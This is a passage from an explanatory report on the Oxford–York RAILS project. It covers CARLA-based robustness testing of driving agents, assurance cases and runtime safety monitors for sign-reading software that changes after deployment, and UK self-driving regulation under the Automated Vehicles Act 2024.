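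Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that they tested S-RAF only on synthetic data from CARLA. They argue that simulation makes it affordable to study failures that are rare or unsafe to stage on a road. That is a good reason to simulate, but the results may not hold on real roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways in which a simulator can mislead engineers. If simulated driving is easier than real driving, the tests give false confidence, and if the simulator produces failures that would never happen on a road, engineers waste time fixing them. S-RAF's mask might give false confidence, since real mud can blur and distort a picture as well as hide part of it.

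Tests on a real car give more reason for caution. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recordings, then fed those that ran fast enough into a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a city street at 20 km/h. One image filter barely changed the software's average steering error on the recordings but led to a collision on the street. Artificial raindrops caused a much larger error on the recordings, yet the car completed its route. S-RAF avoids part of this mismatch between recordings and road because its agents drive instead of processing recordings, but nobody has published a comparison of its scores with a real vehicle's behaviour.

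The choice of agents was another weakness. Omeiza and colleagues explain that few developers publish their software. But S-RAF's best agent, InterFuser, was out of date before the paper appeared. Jaeger and colleagues had released TransFuser++ in 2023, and it scored 69 on the routes where InterFuser averaged 47.

The researchers left transparency out of the score because they considered their assessment of it too subjective. They instead listed what each developer had published and whether the agent could explain its decisions. None of the three agents could do so in terms people would understand. Leaving transparency out is reasonable, but an agent could then rank first without providing anything an accident investigator could use. The selection also favoured openness, since the team could only test agents whose code and model weights were available.

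### Later use and newer tests

The paper had tested few agents, so the researchers invited more through the CARLA RAI Challenge, which accepted entries from 2 September to 30 November 2024. The organisers planned a workshop to present the results. According to the challenge's instructions, they supplied 50 routes for training and 26 for checking an agent, and kept the final evaluation routes secret. This would have been a much better test than the one in the paper, but the challenge's website still lists the workshop date as "TBC", and no results appear to have been published.

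Other researchers have made little use of S-RAF so far. Wong and colleagues cite it and its leaderboard as similar to the effort they propose for deliberate attacks, but they did not use its code. They also say the leaderboard compares bias and environmental impact, although it does not measure bias.

More recent experiments run some of the same kinds of test on a larger scale. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests agents in CARLA with a corrupted camera, a corrupted lidar and both at once, and averages the results of three runs of each full set of routes. Omeiza and colleagues say S-RAF can examine combined failures, but they report results only for separate ones.

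Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, compared each unusual situation with an ordinary one at the same place and in the same traffic. They tested seven learned driving models on 200 short routes with three random starting conditions. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in the unusual situations. The four strongest models did worst when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In those cases, a combined measure of their driving score and success rate fell by 53.6%. In S-RAF, data drift had almost no effect on any agent, probably because the simulated drift was too mild, although the two studies used different agents and tasks. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results would carry over to real roads.

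Some researchers now test driving models on recordings of real scenes. NAVSIM v2, which OpenDriveLab used in its 2025 competition, supplements these recordings with traffic that reacts and artificial views from positions the original camera never occupied.

Even a thorough test of sensor faults would miss much of what makes a car dangerous. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They propose that an independent tester first put each vehicle through set situations, then estimate its crash rate in realistic simulated traffic. To keep the simulation manageable, the simulator makes dangerous events more frequent and corrects for this when calculating the rate. Unlike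 a robustness driving score of 34.5, this rate could be compared by a regulator with the crash rate of human drivers.

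## Assuring and governing vehicles that change after deployment

Suppose regulators approve a car whose software reads speed signs from camera images. The manufacturer has tested the software on thousands of photographs and shown that it rarely makes a mistake. Two years later, a council puts up a new type of electronic sign that looks different through a camera. The manufacturer also sends every car new software that is better at spotting cyclists but processes signs slightly differently. The car still has its approval, but the evidence for its safety comes from testing the old software on the old signs.

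RAILS studied this problem. Kunze told Riley that the team distinguished external change, in the environment around a system, from internal change, in the system itself. The new signs are an external change and the new software is an internal one. External change is easier to miss because a manufacturer knows when it updates its own software, but a council may not tell the manufacturer about new signs.

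According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS)*, the project would extend RoAD's work from data to processes such as risk assessment and learning, and from cars to drones. The *Lars Kunze ORI case study*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, also includes maritime systems in the project's scope. But the project's two known experiments, S-RAF and a safety monitor for sign-reading software, both concern cars.

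### What the project promised

When it announced the funding, the Responsible Technology Institute listed four products:

- a responsibility "map", based on what experts and the public think about autonomous systems
- a cloud-based model for working out what caused a system's behaviour and who should answer for it
- an assurance case for systems that keep learning or adapting after deployment
- an adaptive governance framework, meaning rules that can change as the systems do

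The assurance work has produced a proposed process and a small experiment, which is more than the other work has produced, but not a finished assurance case for a learning system.

It is unclear whether the team published the map of who is responsible for what. The institute described what experts said in interviews and at a workshop, but those comments are only material for making such a map.

The cloud-based model was supposed to outlast the project and be open to other researchers. S-RAF is open to them, but it cannot trace a crash to its cause or establish who is accountable. It is unclear whether the team built a separate model that could do this, although Kunze's later PACER project has a similar aim. It is unclear, too, whether the team published the governance framework.

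### What the experts said

RAILS began with interviews with specialists, who had different preconceptions about responsibility. In June 2022 the team invited partners to Worcester College, Oxford, to discuss these preconceptions. The participants included Amazon Web Services, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and two driving technology companies, Oxbotica and Imperium Drive. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Responsible AI* summarises the themes but does not record how many people took part or who held which view.

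One theme was the belief that machines, unlike people, do not make mistakes. The institute's example is the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of British sub-postmasters faced prosecution on the basis that the accounting software could not be wrong. Engineers expect machines to fail sometimes, but if the public does not, a manufacturer could release a car it considers safe enough and lose the public's trust after the first serious crash.

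However, the workshop's evidence about the public came from experts, and a later survey suggests the opposite. In Lancaster University Management School's *54 Degrees Issue 19*, the sociologist Joe Deville describes hundreds of responses to a survey of National Highways' customer panel. Respondents had little confidence in self-driving vehicles and worried about hackers and the lack of human judgement. The sample was not fully representative, but these respondents clearly did not think the vehicles were infallible. People who distrust a machine may still be less forgiving when it fails, so manufacturers could face demands for perfection anyway.

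The workshop also discussed the cost of meeting such demands. A car that almost never failed might be too expensive for the elderly and disabled people it was supposed to help. The institute gives no figures, and the argument depends on people buying the cars, whereas a driverless taxi spreads the cost of its sensors over many passengers. Britain has started with services of this kind. Its rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

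### Should self-driving be boring?

The institute concluded that self-driving cars should become boring, as flying has. RoAD's researchers had linked public trust in flying to accident investigation. The institute's account of the RAILS workshop gives other reasons for that trust: companies admit errors, regulators set common safety standards, and staff can report mistakes without blame. The institute thought self-driving cars needed similar arrangements and much less hype.

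There is a strong case for those arrangements because they help people find and fix faults, whatever the public thinks. The case for being boring is weaker, since flying became routine after a long record of safety, and quieter marketing would not give cars that record. Air passengers also choose to fly, whereas a pedestrian is exposed to a self-driving car without choosing to be and may not benefit from it.

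In the Post Office scandal, misplaced trust in mundane accounting software did great harm. People likewise need to keep questioning, even after the novelty has worn off, a car whose software changes every few months.

Later research also suggests that the public will accept imperfect self-driving cars if someone explains the safety standard. The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, describes six public workshops on whether self-driving cars should match a "careful and competent" human driver. Participants moderately supported this standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. The consultation also cites a report by DG Cities, which found that publicity about a car's safety features worked better than publicity about human error. Manufacturers may therefore do better to explain how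 their cars are safe than to say as little as possible.

### The Edinburgh Declaration

The programme's responsibility projects also tried to agree on what responsibility meant. According to Responsible AI UK's web page *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, four project teams met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023 to share early findings and look for common ground. They set out that common ground in a declaration and planned an expanded version with concrete examples.

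Deville writes that the declaration calls for four key shifts. One is to see responsibility as "relational" instead of tied to particular people or technologies. If the car in the opening example misreads a sign and hits someone, the council's choice of sign, the manufacturer's update and the regulator's tests may all have contributed. Looking for one culprit could leave the other two problems unfixed. But an injured person needs someone to claim against, and when many organisations share responsibility, each can blame the others.

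RAILS was one of the four teams, but its role in wording the declaration is unknown. RAi UK lists no signatories on its page and notes that the declaration does not necessarily represent the wider programme's views. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, a member of the RAILS team, later spoke at a public discussion inspired by the declaration, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Technomoral Conversations* (2024).

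The meeting also helps settle how many projects the responsibility call funded, which was very probably four. Ibrahim Habli and Shannon Vallor, who led two of the other projects, both told Riley in May 2023 that there were four. RAi UK gives the same number, and UKRI had offered up to four grants. The institute announced that there were three, perhaps before the last award was confirmed.

### Keeping an assurance case valid

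An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers at York, who led this part of RAILS, had already developed AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine-learning components. Its six stages cover, in order, what safety means for the component, its requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. A company that retrained the component would normally have to go through all six again.

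In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (February 2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed reducing the work by having developers keep the parts of the assurance case that a change does not affect and reassess the rest.

The developers first search the assurance case for assumptions that could stop being true, and design monitors to check them. If they trained a speech recogniser only on adults, for example, a monitor should detect other voices. If a car on a British motorway reports a 30 mph sign, its satellite position can show that the reading is probably wrong. Frequent emergency stops or handovers to a human driver are more general warnings.

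When a monitor raises an alert, or the developers want to improve the component, Picardi and colleagues expect people who understand the assurance case, not software, to assess what the change affects. Sometimes it is enough to restrict where the system is used. The manufacturer in the opening example could stop its cars driving themselves in towns with the new signs, and amend the case to match. Otherwise, it could retrain the sign reader on photographs of the new signs, perhaps keeping most of the neural network fixed. It would have to justify how it collected and labelled the new photographs, but could keep its evidence about the old ones. It would then update the monitors, because the new case may contain new assumptions.

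The saving depends on knowing what a change has not affected, and Picardi and colleagues accept that even a small change to the training data can affect a model unpredictably. If most of the network is kept the same, the part that changes can still alter the answer for any image. A company could reuse its records about the old photographs, but it should test the new model on all of those photographs again.

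Picardi and colleagues had no strategy yet for assuring only part of a model that developers train in steps, and no guidance on when to gather more data, relabel existing data or restrict the system's use. They left both to future work and reported no experiment.

They also considered only offline retraining, in which developers update a model with batches of data instead of letting it learn continuously in use. RAILS had promised an assurance case for systems that keep learning in operation. Such systems are harder to assure because a new version may be in use before anyone has examined it.

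### A monitor for speed signs

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from June 2024, the month RAILS ended. Five York researchers worked on it with Kunze and Omeiza of Oxford, with funding from RAILS and a York safety programme. A car on the road cannot check whether it has read a sign correctly, because it has no correct answer to compare against. The team built a monitor that uses the same image to estimate how reliable the sign-recognition system is in those conditions.

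They began with 4,110 small photographs of German speed signs, which the sign reader classified with 98% accuracy. They chose two likely problems, haze and blur, and applied each at five levels, including zero. This gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

To add haze, they mixed every pixel with a haze colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, C is the haze colour and ε is the strength of the haze, from 0 to 1. If a dark pixel has a brightness of 50, the haze has a brightness of 200 and ε is 0.4, the pixel's new brightness is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110. To add blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

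The team then measured the sign reader's accuracy on each combination and assigned it to one of three safety levels.

| Sign reader's accuracy | What the car should do | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to just under 70% | Limit its top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

Finally, they trained a second neural network to predict an image's safety level. It was right 92% of the time. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right 60% of the time, since 15 of the 25 combinations have that safety level.

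The test was easy, though. The team divided the images at random, so almost every photograph in the test set was also in the training set with a different amount of haze or blur. The team did not test the monitor on unfamiliar levels of haze or blur, or on real fog. Vardal and colleagues call their results initial and say the method needs more realistic trials.

An overall accuracy of 92% also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a dangerous haze is worse than slowing down unnecessarily. False alarms still matter, because people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many. At ten camera images a second, the monitor would be wrong almost once a second if the same error rate applied. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several warnings before acting, which would prevent many false alarms but delay the response to a real problem.

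The thresholds for the safety levels are also lenient, since a car could "drive normally" while misreading almost a third of speed signs. They were only examples, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own by analysing what happens when the car misreads a sign.

The main limitation for RAILS is that the monitor learned to recognise only haze and blur. On a clear day, it would probably rate the council's new electronic sign as normal even if the sign reader could not read it. A software update to the sign reader could also make the monitor's ratings wrong, because they are based on the old version's accuracy. The manufacturer would have to measure the new version's accuracy and retrain the monitor.

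### A driving test for cars

Kunze told Riley that RAILS was also looking at a driving test for autonomous vehicles, which would draw on the project's simulations and assurance cases. The team was considering whether to base the test on the process behind a vehicle or on the vehicle's performance. Kunze also asked whether to monitor vehicles at fixed intervals, such as yearly, or whenever their software changes. It is unclear whether the team published a design for the test.

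An advantage of a performance test is that examiners do not need to understand the software. But an examiner learns less about a car from a short drive than about a person. Learners see the road much as other people do, whereas a car might handle every junction on the route and later miss something that no human would. The test would need to include many simulated situations, with an assurance case for why they were enough.

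The British government has since taken up a similar idea. According to *Automated vehicles*, the agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for self-driving vehicles. They will first use these to assess commercial pilot schemes and expect them to support full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard, which would compare the vehicle with a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner.

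There is no evidence that RAILS prompted the British framework, and others were asking for something similar. The RAC Foundation's *Development and deployment of self-driving vehicles* (2022) recommended an assessment closer to the human driving test seven months before Kunze's interview.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 handles change by making one organisation responsible for how a vehicle drives itself for as long as the vehicle is in use. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) calls this organisation the authorised self-driving entity. The entity must keep the vehicle safe and legal, and show that it can pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life. In the opening example, the entity would have to act whether the problem came from the council's signs or the entity's own update. This makes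 it clearer to the public who is responsible than shared responsibility does, and investigators can still examine what the council did.

It also partly answers the question Vallor raised with Riley about who should pay to monitor these systems. Vallor did not want companies to assess themselves. Under the Act, the company pays to keep the vehicle safe, and public bodies check the result.

A vehicle needs type approval, which covers its technical standards, and then authorisation, which depends on whether it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A regulator will monitor vehicles in use and can fine the company or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

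The government can require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities and insurers. Sharing the data for an unauthorised purpose is a crime. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to establish their causes without assigning blame, as existing investigation branches do for air, rail and sea accidents.

Much of this resembles what participants in the RAILS workshop admired in aviation. But the Act builds on a review that the Law Commissions completed in January 2022, the month RAILS began. RAILS therefore came too late to contribute to the review, although RoAD had done so. RAILS could have influenced the later legislation, but there is no documented case of it doing so.

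The law has not yet settled the question that RAILS started with. In its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the Department for Transport asked how to manage software changes and when a vehicle should need authorising again. Requiring full authorisation for every update would delay urgent repairs, but exempting small updates would be risky because a small change can have large effects. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of driving tests after every update, and require full authorisation when a company wants its cars to drive in new places or do new things. Transfer assurance could help the company decide what else to check.

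The government's ten draft safety principles, published in June 2026, deal more directly with changes in a vehicle's surroundings. Under them, vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions, recognise the limits of their design and stay within them. A monitor like York's could help vehicles do this. The government left software updates to the conditions of authorisation. It left explainability to other parts of the rules, so the principles do not require a car to explain its decisions.

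It also rejected a numerical safety target, because early British fleets will be too small to measure reliably against one. Ministers must instead report each year on how well self-driving vehicles perform. A yearly report could come too late to catch a fault from an update to one model, so the regulator will need to look at the data much sooner.

The new UN regulation will make assurance cases part of approval by requiring a structured safety case and monitoring in service. The government expects it to take effect in early 2027.

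The British rules will take longer. In mid-2026 the government had not responded to the evidence it collected on the wider framework, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Its consultation on the safety principles was due to close on 9 September. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final version would come before it in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole Act, including authorisation, to be in operation in the second half of that year.
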